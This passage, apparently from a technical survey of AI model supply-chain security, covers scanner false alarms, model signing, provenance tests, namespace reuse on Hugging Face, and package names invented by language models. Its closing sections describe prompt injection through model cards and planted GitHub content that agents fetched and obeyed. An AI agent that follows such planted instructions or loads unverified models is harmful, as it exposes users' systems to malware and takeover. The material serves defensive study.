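Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when malicious models are rare. Suppose the Hub has 3 million model repositories and 0.04% of them, or 1,200, are malicious. Ali and Case found a similar rate when they scanned 105,000 recent uploads and confirmed 41 malicious models. Suppose also that a scanner catches 95% of malicious repositories and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

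The scanner would catch 1,140 of the malicious repositories. It would also flag 29,988 of the 2,998,800 harmless ones, for a total of 31,128 alarms. About 3.7% of the alarms would be real, so reviewers would dismiss about 26 harmless repositories for each malicious one. At five minutes per alarm, the review would take nearly 2,600 hours. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,600 harmless repositories.

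Ali and Case ran four static scanners on 10,000 models from the Hub, and together the scanners flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed that eight of those (1.4%) were malicious. Using several scanners adds up their false alarms, so a single well-chosen scanner would do better.

The results also improve if the scanner has fewer files to check. Suppose only one repository in ten contains files that can run code, and all 1,200 malicious repositories are among them. The same scanner would then raise about 3,000 false alarms, and 28% of all its alarms would be real. Publishers who switch to safetensors therefore make it easier to find attacks in the remaining pickle files.

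### Flagged models in public code

Software that already uses a model can keep using it after the model is flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced what happened to 16,977 models on the Hub that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for each model's exact name, and used the Hub's records to find models and applications built on the flagged ones.

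The researchers found 21,313 mentions of the models in 5,040 public code repositories. These mentions covered 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%. Some of the repositories produced software packages, 185 in total and mostly containers, which can carry a reference to a flagged model into working systems. Publishers had fine-tuned 136 of the flagged models into 419 new ones, and 1,239 Spaces, the applications hosted on the Hub, referred to a flagged model.

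One small sentiment analysis model, with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces. Of the 24 models fine-tuned from it, only four had moved to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues then studied how programs use these models. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and traced each model's name through the code to the function that downloads or loads the model. An algorithm searched these traces for recurring patterns. In some, the code passed the name straight to a loading function. In others, the code first passed the name through a variable or another function, or loaded the model only under some condition, such as when no saved copy existed. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or the model's origin.

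The researchers also compared the loading code with the reason for each flag, and found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the reported risk. In 48 places the code set `trust_remote_code=True`. The total of 553 probably overstates the danger, because it includes code that doesn't set `weights_only`, which newer versions of PyTorch turn on by default.

A flag also doesn't mean that a model is malicious. The flagged model with the most descendants, Ultralytics' YOLO11, accounts for 100 of the 419 fine-tuned models. *DITTO* examined a file from the same repository and judged it harmless, although all three older scanners had flagged it. The most-mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for software tests.

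A mention also doesn't show that anybody ran the model, since the name may sit in code nobody uses any more. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name from parts. The pattern search could also have overlooked rare checks, or checks a company makes elsewhere, such as on its own download server. Because Nguyen and colleagues studied only flagged models, their results can't show whether a flag makes developers less likely to use a model.

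The finding about missing checks is more convincing than the count of dangerous models, because it doesn't depend on whether models were flagged correctly. If someone stole a publisher's account and replaced its files, most of this code would probably load the replacements without checking them itself.

### Can a program act on a scan result?

A warning on a web page doesn't reach a program that downloads a model without opening the page. In 2024, Protect AI pointed out that a program could download and load a flagged model without receiving a warning. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues still found no mechanism that alerts a program when it loads a model known to be vulnerable.

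Programs can request the scan results. A reply in the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results* points to the `expand` option, which adds security results when a program lists the files in a repository. The server then returns 50 files per page instead of 1,000, because the request takes more work. Hugging Face's *Interface* documentation for its JavaScript client also lists a security status for files. A developer could therefore write a build job that checks every file before downloading it.

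A new upload may have no scan result for several minutes, so a strict program should refuse files without one. It should also request the scan result and the download for the same commit hash, because `main` can change between the two requests and the result may then not cover the downloaded files.

Some companies enforce scan results on a server between their staff and the Hub. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule that rejects every model the Hub's scan did not mark "SAFE". Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Scan Results* describes a commercial scanner that lets programs read its decision to allow or block a model.

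Such a rule works the same way for a person, a build job or an agent, but its decisions are only as accurate as the scan. A rule that accepted only "safe" files would reject 3,704 (39%) of the 9,544 popular pickle files in the *DITTO* survey, including models from NVIDIA and IBM. It would still accept a malicious file that every scanner had missed.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding warnings or approval steps to the functions programs use to download models. Many machine-learning libraries rely on the same few functions from Hugging Face, so changing them would affect many programs. An agent could still bypass the warnings or approval steps by downloading the file with an ordinary web request.

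## 2023 to 2026: signing models and recording their origin

Scanners look for harmful code, whereas a digital signature lets a program check who released a file. If an intruder steals a publisher's access token and uploads a replacement that no scanner flags, a program that requires the publisher's signature will still reject it, unless the intruder can also sign as the publisher.

A publisher uses a secret private key to calculate a signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the data has changed.

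In 2023, the Hub already let users sign individual commits. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who can upload but doesn't check the author's name on a commit, so a user can upload changes under the name "Elon Musk". To prove authorship, publishers can create keys with GPG, an encryption program, add the public key to their account and sign each commit to get the "Verified" label.

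Hardly anyone did this. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared the Hub with three services that distribute ordinary software:

| Service | Share signed in 2023 | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (containers) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face Hub (commits) | 0.06% | 23.9% |

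Publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits to the Hub, but only 296, or about one commit in 6,800, had a valid signature. Searches found no newer count on this scale.

Maven Central was the only one of the four that required signatures, which probably explains its high signing rate. Even there, more than a quarter of the signatures failed, nearly always because of a problem with the public key, such as an expired or missing one. Docker Hub's signing tool automated most of the signing process and didn't let users upload a bad signature. PyPI stopped accepting GPG-style signatures in May 2023.

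The researchers couldn't find out why so many signatures on the Hub failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys and declined to share them. A user who asked for the keys in the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys* learned that the site didn't offer them and had no planned date for doing so. Without the keys, a program that downloads a model generally has to trust the website's "Verified" label.

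### How model signing works

A newer method covers the whole model and doesn't require publishers to look after a key for years. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing library for "any type of model format and models of any size". Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the file format that followed in June. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

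1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes a manifest, which is a list of the files' paths and hashes.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, usually named `model.sig`, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, the program also records the signature in a public log.
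5. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the downloaded files again, compares the results with the manifest, and checks the manifest's signature and the signer's identity.

One signature is enough for any number of files, because the manifest contains all their hashes. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how their version of the library handles very large files. It splits a file into one-gigabyte chunks C₁ to Cₙ, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of results:

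H( H(C₁) ‖ H(C₂) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining strings end to end. A computer with many processor cores can hash the chunks in parallel. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama 3.1 405B took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading the disk. Checking a signature took about six milliseconds, not counting the hashing.

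### Signing by identity

Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key or with a certificate from their company. With Sigstore, they instead prove control of an account and never store a private key.

Suppose a laboratory signs its models as release@example.org. The signing program creates a new pair of keys. The release manager logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming the address. The program sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that links the key to the address and is typically valid for ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and can then delete the private key. Rekor sends back a proof that the log contains the entry, and the laboratory uploads this proof with the signature.

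An attacker who breaks into the laboratory a month after a model is signed will find no signing key, but one who takes over the release manager's account can sign models just as the manager can.

The user has to know whose signature to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires both an identity and an identity provider. Without these, the check would be almost useless, because an attacker can produce a valid signature with their own account.

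Rekor's operators can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. The design comes from Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs for website certificates that engineers created after intruders broke into the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. With a public log, users can confirm that they received the same version of a model as everyone else. Publishers can also look for signatures in their name that they didn't make. The log doesn't block fraudulent signatures, though, and they may go unnoticed if the publisher never checks.

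### One changed byte, and a different model

In this example, a model has three files. The publisher signs a manifest of their hashes, and somebody later changes one byte of the tokenizer file on the server. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 4e1a… | 4e1a… |
| `tokenizer.json` | 91c7… | d20b… |
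| `model.safetensors` | 7bf3… | 7bf3… |

The second row doesn't match, so the program stops without loading the model. The attacker could put d20b… in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature on the manifest would no longer be valid. Signing the new manifest from another account would produce a valid signature with the wrong identity. The attacker's last option is to delete `model.sig` and hope the program treats the model as unsigned and loads it anyway. A program therefore has to stop when the signature is missing or wrong.

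The attacker could also replace all three files and `model.sig` with those of another model from the same publisher, such as last year's version, which has a known fault, or an experimental model that the laboratory signed for testing. Every hash would match the manifest, the signature would be valid and the identity would be correct, so the program would load the wrong model.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out this weakness in a plan for automatic checks. He proposes that the program check the signer's identity together with the model's name in the signed statement, and its version if there is one. Pinning also prevents the swap, but a pin needs updating for each release, whereas a rule based on the signer's identity accepts new releases automatically.

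Publishers can also leave a release open to attack by signing only part of it. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the attack succeeded when the signature covered the weights but not the templates and metadata. Signing the whole release and checking the signature before use would have stopped it. Few publishers on open hubs do this, according to the study, because people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable. The OpenSSF format can cover every file in the folder, but a publisher or user can tell the tool to ignore some of them.

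### The argument for signing every model

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs have the same weaknesses as other software distribution services but few of their protections. They compare training a model with building a program. The training data corresponds roughly to the outside components a program depends on, the training code to its source code, and the finished weights to the program users install. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, and the researchers list real cases at several. In one, other researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Some account holders could change hundreds of models, so a single leaked token could affect many users.

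The researchers doubt that technology can prevent all such attacks, because many depend on malware or deceiving people. They propose making tampering detectable instead, by having publishers sign models at upload and record the signatures in Rekor. Hubs could make signing the default and, since publishers already log in to upload, confirm their identity to Sigstore. They could also check each signature on arrival and show users the result.

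They also answer the objections that signing adds too much overhead and that machine-learning tools change too quickly for a standard to last. Their measurements contradict the first objection. To the second, they reply that the least stable tools are the frameworks developers use to build models, and that hubs can adopt signing without any change to those frameworks.

The cost argument is convincing. The proposal to have hubs confirm identities is weaker, because a signature based on a hub login is only as secure as that login. An attacker who takes over an account could both upload and sign a model. Signing also does little against some of the attacks the researchers list. An impostor with a name similar to a famous laboratory's can sign honestly under its own name, and a laboratory that unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the resulting model as usual.

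The researchers acknowledge that a signature doesn't show what a model does or how its publisher made it, so it can't rule out a backdoor. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain phrase or image.

### Converted copies lose the link to the original

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the weights that the original laboratory released. Quantizing rounds the weights to lower precision so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and it is usually done by someone outside the laboratory. The laboratory's signature doesn't cover the new file, and a signature from the converter shows only who released the copy, not whether the conversion is faithful.

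An outsider could test a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. Programmers already do this with ordinary software, and more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, come out identical when rebuilt. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined whether GGUF files can be reproduced in the same way, using 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the Hub.

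None of the 198 repositories recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The source weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but only 19 named the version of the conversion program, and none described the computer and compiler settings. The GGUF format has no field for these settings, which accounts for much of the failure.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the model cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format. They worked out two missing details: a compiler setting that affects how the processor rounds numbers and, for some models, the precision used for each block of weights. With these details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A single compiler setting also made the output identical on every platform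 they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If converters adopted that setting and published the details of their conversions, outsiders could check many more of these files.

Comparing files that are only similar is much less reliable. Normal differences between computers can hide small changes to about 0.2% of the weights, and the researchers' statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted change to one part of the model. Even an exact match doesn't prove the original is safe, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. Converting them without tampering will then produce the harmful model.

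### Attestations and hardware-backed records

An attestation can record more of a model's history than a signature on its files can. The person or system that carried out a step lists the inputs, the tools and the output, and signs the list. One proposed standard, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual draft, would record the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion program. Liu and Tsai found that none of the specifications they examined, including this one, required a record of which calibration data the converter used, although that data affects the result.

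A dishonest publisher can sign a false attestation as easily as a true one. Some research systems therefore use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation. The hardware, instead of the publisher, signs a statement of which program ran on which data.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several systems for verifying a model's origin or properties. AICert links the finished model to its training settings and dataset hashes in one hardware-backed record. Laminator uses hardware to confirm statements about a model's properties, and Atlas combines protected hardware with public logs to track a model from one stage to the next.

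These records could expose a laboratory that lied about its dataset. They can't show that the dataset was clean, since training on poisoned data in protected hardware also produces an accurate record. Users must also trust the company that made the processor.

Cryptography could in principle replace the hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, someone can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a laboratory could prove that it followed a certain training procedure while keeping its data private. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues found no such system that worked for large models with proofs of a reasonable size and running time.

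### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model, based on the lists of components that many companies keep for software. It covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance, according to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*. A model card may contain the same information, but as ordinary text that a program can't easily use. With a bill of materials, a company's download server could, for example, reject every model with an unsuitable licence.

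Erfan and colleagues tested how much of a bill a program could fill in from the information publishers already provide. They ran a free generator on 97,940 models on the Hub with more than 100 downloads each. The generator scores each bill's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no bill scored above 68.7.

The generator creates the required fields itself, such as the format version and serial number, so these were always complete. The model-card part, which covers datasets, limitations and safety risks, was on average only 19.5% complete. About 73% of the 97,940 bills named a licence and 39% named a dataset, but only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model.

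Some of the low scores are due to the tool. Three of the five metadata fields were empty for almost every model, which suggests that the Hub has no standard place for that information or that the generator doesn't look for it. The scores also measure only whether a field is filled in, so a publisher who named the wrong dataset would get the same credit as one who named the right one.

### Tracing one model to another

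Knowing a model's parent helps users find out whether a fault in one model affects others. For instance, when researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, people who run models fine-tuned from it need to know. The Hub lets publishers name the parent in a `base_model` tag.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%) had a tag identifying a parent model. Only 7.1% had a tag for a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no parent to list, so the 29.6% doesn't measure how complete the records are. It doesn't measure their accuracy either, because publishers fill in the tag themselves.

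Missing tags can break a long chain of descent. If a publisher fine-tunes Llama 3, merges the result with another model and quantizes the merged version, one undocumented step can hide everything before it. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a study of people who publish and use models, 36% of publishers and 24% of users raised the problem of hidden intermediate steps. The study concludes that incomplete records, rather than a lack of interest, are why people rarely trace a model's descent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) adds that methods for reconstructing family trees from declared links can't place a model that declares none.

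In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use statistical tests to look for evidence of descent by comparing two models' weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately should not resemble each other in detail, even if the models learned from the same text. Fine-tuning changes the starting weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles the original.

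The internal units of a neural network have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections produces a model that behaves identically. If two models are unrelated, the original order of the first should match the second no better than a shuffled order does. To decide how much resemblance is too much, the test makes many shuffled copies of the first model and measures how similar each one is to the second. If it makes 999 copies and the models are unrelated, the chance that the original is more similar than all the copies is at most 1 in 1,000. This limit on false alarms holds whatever data the developers trained on.

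A thief could defeat the basic test by shuffling the stolen model's units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that matches units by how they respond to text. This test has no exact error rate, but in their experiments it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones. It also identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to start training the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

As with malware scans, even a low error rate produces many false alarms across the whole Hub. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a search through all 3 million models could report about 3,000 unrelated ones as relatives, so the test works best for checking a specific suspicion. By itself, the test also shows only that two models are related, not whether one is the other's parent, child or sibling.

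Other tests need only a model's answers, so they work when a company keeps its weights secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to the suspected parent and child and counts how often their outputs agree. It does the same for the child and a set of unrelated control models. If the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control, the test classifies it as a descendant. The result depends on the choice of controls, because unrelated models trained on similar data may agree more often than the controls would suggest.

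*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of a model's training data to detect other models derived from it. A language model tends to memorize recent training text better than older text, and models derived from it retain some of that pattern. The method gives exact error rates, but it requires at least part of the original training data in the right order, which many developers won't disclose. It also requires either a large amount of output from the suspected copy or training additional models. These requirements make it better suited to a dispute between two companies than to a routine check before a download.

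### Datasets that change after publication

A dataset can change without any change to the files that its publisher signed. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves. The publisher can sign the list, and a user can pin it to one revision, but the pictures remain on other people's websites. If a website's domain registration lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put different pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's pictures, even though the signature on the list is still valid.

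The publisher can reduce this risk by listing a hash of each picture next to its address, so that a download program can discard any picture that has changed. The program will also discard pictures that have changed harmlessly, such as a photograph replaced by a smaller version, and the collection will shrink as websites disappear. Storing the pictures in the dataset repository avoids both problems, but it takes far more space and may infringe copyright.

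Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for developers to answer questions about their training data without publishing it. The developer hashes every item, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the developer publishes the final hash, its root, with the model.

To prove that the tree contains an item, the developer reveals only the neighbouring hashes on the path from that item to the root. Anyone can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. With 100 million items, the path has about 27 steps. To prove that an item is absent, the developer also uses a secret function that assigns each possible item a fixed place in the tree. Others can check the assignment but can't calculate it themselves. If an item's place is empty, the item isn't in the tree. Random values mixed into the hashes keep the other items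 private.

Building a tree of 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took a tiny fraction of a second. The main weakness is that a developer could leave a copyrighted book out of the tree and still train on it. The root is evidence of what the developer trained on only if a regulator, protected hardware or a further proof confirms that the developer used exactly those items. The scheme also matches items exactly, so a copy of the book with one comma changed would count as a different item.

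### Who signs in 2026

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and users can check a model with the OpenSSF tool. Under the instructions, though, users download NVIDIA's certificate from the same service that provides the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace both, so a careful user would save the certificate, check it against another source and use the saved copy from then on.

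IBM introduced signatures for all versions of its Granite 4.0 models on the Hugging Face Hub. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check models up to version 4.2 by Sigstore identity and models from version 5.0 onward with a DigiCert certificate, so a program that handles both generations needs two sets of rules. IBM still calls signing experimental and warns that future changes may break existing checks.

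Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, may be the next to adopt the OpenSSF format. Meiklejohn and colleagues thanked its staff for working on the integration, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, lists Kaggle among its adopters. Searches found no confirmation that Kaggle's users can check signatures yet. On the Hugging Face Hub, individual publishers such as IBM can upload an OpenSSF signature as an ordinary file, but the Hub's own documented signing system is still the optional GPG one.

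### Does anyone check?

Signing a model protects users only if they check the signature, and there is little evidence that they do. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of origin checks in public code that loads flagged models. Kliukovkin writes that checking is still a manual task on the servers that run models. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks downloaded files for errors, but according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, users have to verify the signature themselves in a separate step.

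Supporters of signing can reply that these are human habits, and that a program will check every download once someone sets it up to do so. There is a precedent in software containers, where many companies run a gatekeeper program that blocks any container with a wrong signature from starting. Models usually escape this check because the server downloads them afterward.

Kliukovkin has proposed closing this gap in KServe, a widely used system for running models on groups of servers. KServe's download program would check each model against an expected hash, a signature or both, and the server wouldn't start if the check failed for any reason. In his tests with a 140-gigabyte model, hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the download time, while hashing it afterwards added 53%. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

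The experiment shows that overhead is a poor reason to skip the check. The harder problem is that most models on public hubs have no signature, so a program that requires one would reject nearly everything. A company can instead review the models it needs and sign them itself, because the OpenSSF signature is a separate file that anyone can create. The company's servers then accept only models with its signature. This doesn't prove who made a model, but it prevents anyone without access to the company's signing identity from replacing the approved files.

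The same rule could work for an agent if the company limits it to a list of approved models. An agent that searches the whole Hub has no such list, and nobody has specified whose signature it should expect. If it takes the expected identity from the model card, an attacker can write the card, sign the model and pass the check. An independent source would have to record who is allowed to sign for each namespace, and update that record when an account changes owners.

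## 2025: model names that change hands and names that agents invent

Most programs have no such record and rely on the namespace alone. A program can therefore reach the wrong publisher if the account has changed owners since a programmer wrote the name down. The name may also have been wrong from the start, because a person confused two similar accounts or a language model made it up.

### Abandoned names on the Hub

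When a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. Both work for Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They explain the method with a fictional company, DentalAI, which publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images.

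If DentalAI deletes its account, programs that request `DentalAI/toothfAIry` get an error. An attacker can then register DentalAI and upload a different model called toothfAIry. The programs start working again, but with the attacker's files.

The switch is harder to notice if the model has moved. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and transfers the model to its own account. The Hub redirects requests for the model's old name to the new one, so nobody has to change any code. The redirect keeps working after the administrators delete the old account. But if an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old title, the Hub delivers that upload instead of following the redirect. Users never see an outage that might have prompted them to check.

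Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers run models from Hugging Face and puts a green check mark beside those Google has verified. Several models with the check mark came from accounts that no longer existed. They registered one of these account names, uploaded their own model in place of the missing one and deployed it through Vertex AI. The model gave them control of the container it ran in, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them a foothold in the customer's cloud environment.

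Unit 42 also found exposed models in Kaggle's catalogue and exposed names in thousands of public code repositories, including some well-known projects. Some of the names were defaults that a program uses when nobody chooses a model. The report gives no exact count, and it describes only the researchers' own takeovers, so it doesn't show how often criminals have used the method.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. This fixes most of the problem, but a scan that only checks whether an account exists would miss a name that someone had already re-registered. Unit 42 mentions no change by Microsoft or Hugging Face in its report and warns that the risk remains.

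Hugging Face neither removes inactive accounts nor transfers their names, according to a reply in the forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. GitHub also refuses requests for names that look unused, except in trademark complaints. GitLab's *Name Squatting Policy* is looser and lets staff reassign a name if its owner doesn't answer two messages.

Deleted accounts are the bigger problem. Searches found no published Hugging Face rule on whether it blocks reuse of their names, or for how long. The rules for renamed organisations are also unclear. An unofficial reply in the thread *How to change your username* collects the public evidence and concludes that this evidence doesn't establish the current policy on redirects.

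### Lookalike names

An attacker who can't get the right name can register a similar one. Hubs make this easier than some software registries, because the attacker can copy the model's name exactly and change only the account name in front of it. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes outsiders registering organisations on the Hub under the names of known companies.

*ConfuGuard* (Jiang, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for names imitating popular ones in six registries, including Hugging Face. Examples include `facebook-llama`, which imitates Meta's real account, `meta-llama`, and `TheBlock`, which imitates `TheBloke`, an account whose converted copy of a Mistral model had 92,000 downloads a month. The tool compares each name with those of popular models by spelling and meaning, checking the account and model names separately. It then uses descriptions,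 version histories and other details to discard harmless matches.

In three months of use at a security company, analysts confirmed 301 threats that the tool had found. Only 63 of these contained malware. Another 230 had deceptive names but no malicious code yet, so calling them attacks is partly a guess about their owners' intent. The tool also raised 1,260 alarms that the researchers counted as false, although analysts had left many of the difficult cases unreviewed. The results combine all six registries, so they don't show how common lookalikes are on the Hub.

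Model names are also harder to police than package names. A package whose name differs from a popular one by a single character is suspicious, but a model whose name ends in "v0.3" instead of "v0.2" is probably the next version. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, warns that ordinary typo detectors will miss attackers who exploit this, though the study had no real case from a model hub to cite.

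In a prominent case in May 2026, somebody uploaded an imitation of OpenAI's model for removing personal information from text, and the imitation infected Windows computers with password-stealing malware. The real model was `openai/privacy-filter` and the imitation was `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, according to The Hacker News (2026). The imitation reached first place on the Hub's list of trending models before Hugging Face disabled it.

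### Names that language models invent

A language model writes names by predicting likely text, so it can produce a plausible name that doesn't exist. An attacker who discovers which names a model tends to invent can register them and wait for someone to use one. This is called slopsquatting, a word that *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces to a conversation between two software developers in April 2025.

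Nearly all the evidence concerns software packages, not models or datasets. The largest study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025), tested 16 language models on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half of the tasks came from the question site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected 576,000 code samples, extracted or asked for the names of the packages each one needed, and checked those names against the full package lists of PyPI and npm, the two languages' main registries.

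Spracklen and colleagues found that 440,445 (19.7%) of 2.23 million package names generated by language models didn't exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker therefore has plenty of predictable names to choose from, although 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model.

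At least one invented package name referred to Hugging Face itself. Language models kept telling users to install `huggingface-cli`, which didn't exist. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads probably came from programs that copy or scan every new package.

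Newer models still make these mistakes. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave, about the same rate as the commercial models of 2024. All five invented 104 names in common, so a malicious package under one of those names could reach users of all four companies' models. The five models had no tools for looking names up, and stronger models have come out since the test in April 2026.

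So far, few people seem to be registering these names. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had become real packages six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. Another 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

Looking names up only partly solves the problem. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, which invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which adds relevant reference material to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%. A program can also check that a package exists before installing it, but this doesn't help if an attacker has already registered the name. In a smaller test, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the names its detector flagged as invented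 were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

Searches found no study of how often language models invent the names of models or datasets. The closest evidence comes from GitHub, where names combine an owner and a project, much as names on the Hub combine an owner and a model or dataset. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to copy projects by name without naming the owners. For recent popular projects, the models made up the owner 92% of the time. The sample had only ten recent projects, and the request encouraged guessing, so the rate on the Hub could be much lower. But people also ask for models by a short name such as "Privacy Filter", and a newly released model may be missing from the agent's training data.

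*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found a similar pattern in skills, which are downloadable sets of instructions for agents. Agents recommended skills that didn't exist, and some invented names recurred in nearly eight of ten attempts. In one experiment, the 500 most common invented names accounted for 57% of recommendations for nonexistent skills.

### How an agent chooses a model

An agent that searches the Hub before downloading is less likely to invent a name, but it still has to choose among real repositories, some of which may be malicious. It can compare names, tags and cards, which uploaders write, as well as download counts and likes, which uploaders can influence.

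In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), HiddenLayer reports that the `Open-OSS` imitation had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and judges both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attacker raised the download count, but it could have been easy, because a request for `config.json` alone counts as a download and a short script can send thousands.

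The attacker had also copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a program from the repository. An agent comparing the two cards with its task would have found them equally suitable, and the counts would have made the imitation look popular. Even an honest card can mislead, because *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that publishers' own test results could be missing or inaccurate.

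A card can also contain text addressed to the agent, such as a claim that this copy replaces the official one or an instruction to change a security setting. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the user's request and the card's text in the same form and can't reliably tell which instructions to follow. Spira and colleagues planted instructions in GitHub projects and skills that agents were likely to fetch by mistake. Across nine applications, the agents fetched the planted material and carried out its instructions in 20% to 100% of trials. Each test had only 10 or 20 trials, and none involved a model hub.

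Searches found no experiment measuring how much weight agents give to downloads, likes or cards when they choose a model. Until someone runs one, a harness would be safer relying on details that an uploader can't easily change. *AgentGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for deceptive packages, discusses research that classes descriptions as easy to manipulate and a package's age as hard to manipulate. But the card is often the only explanation of what a model does, so an agent that ignored it would choose less well.

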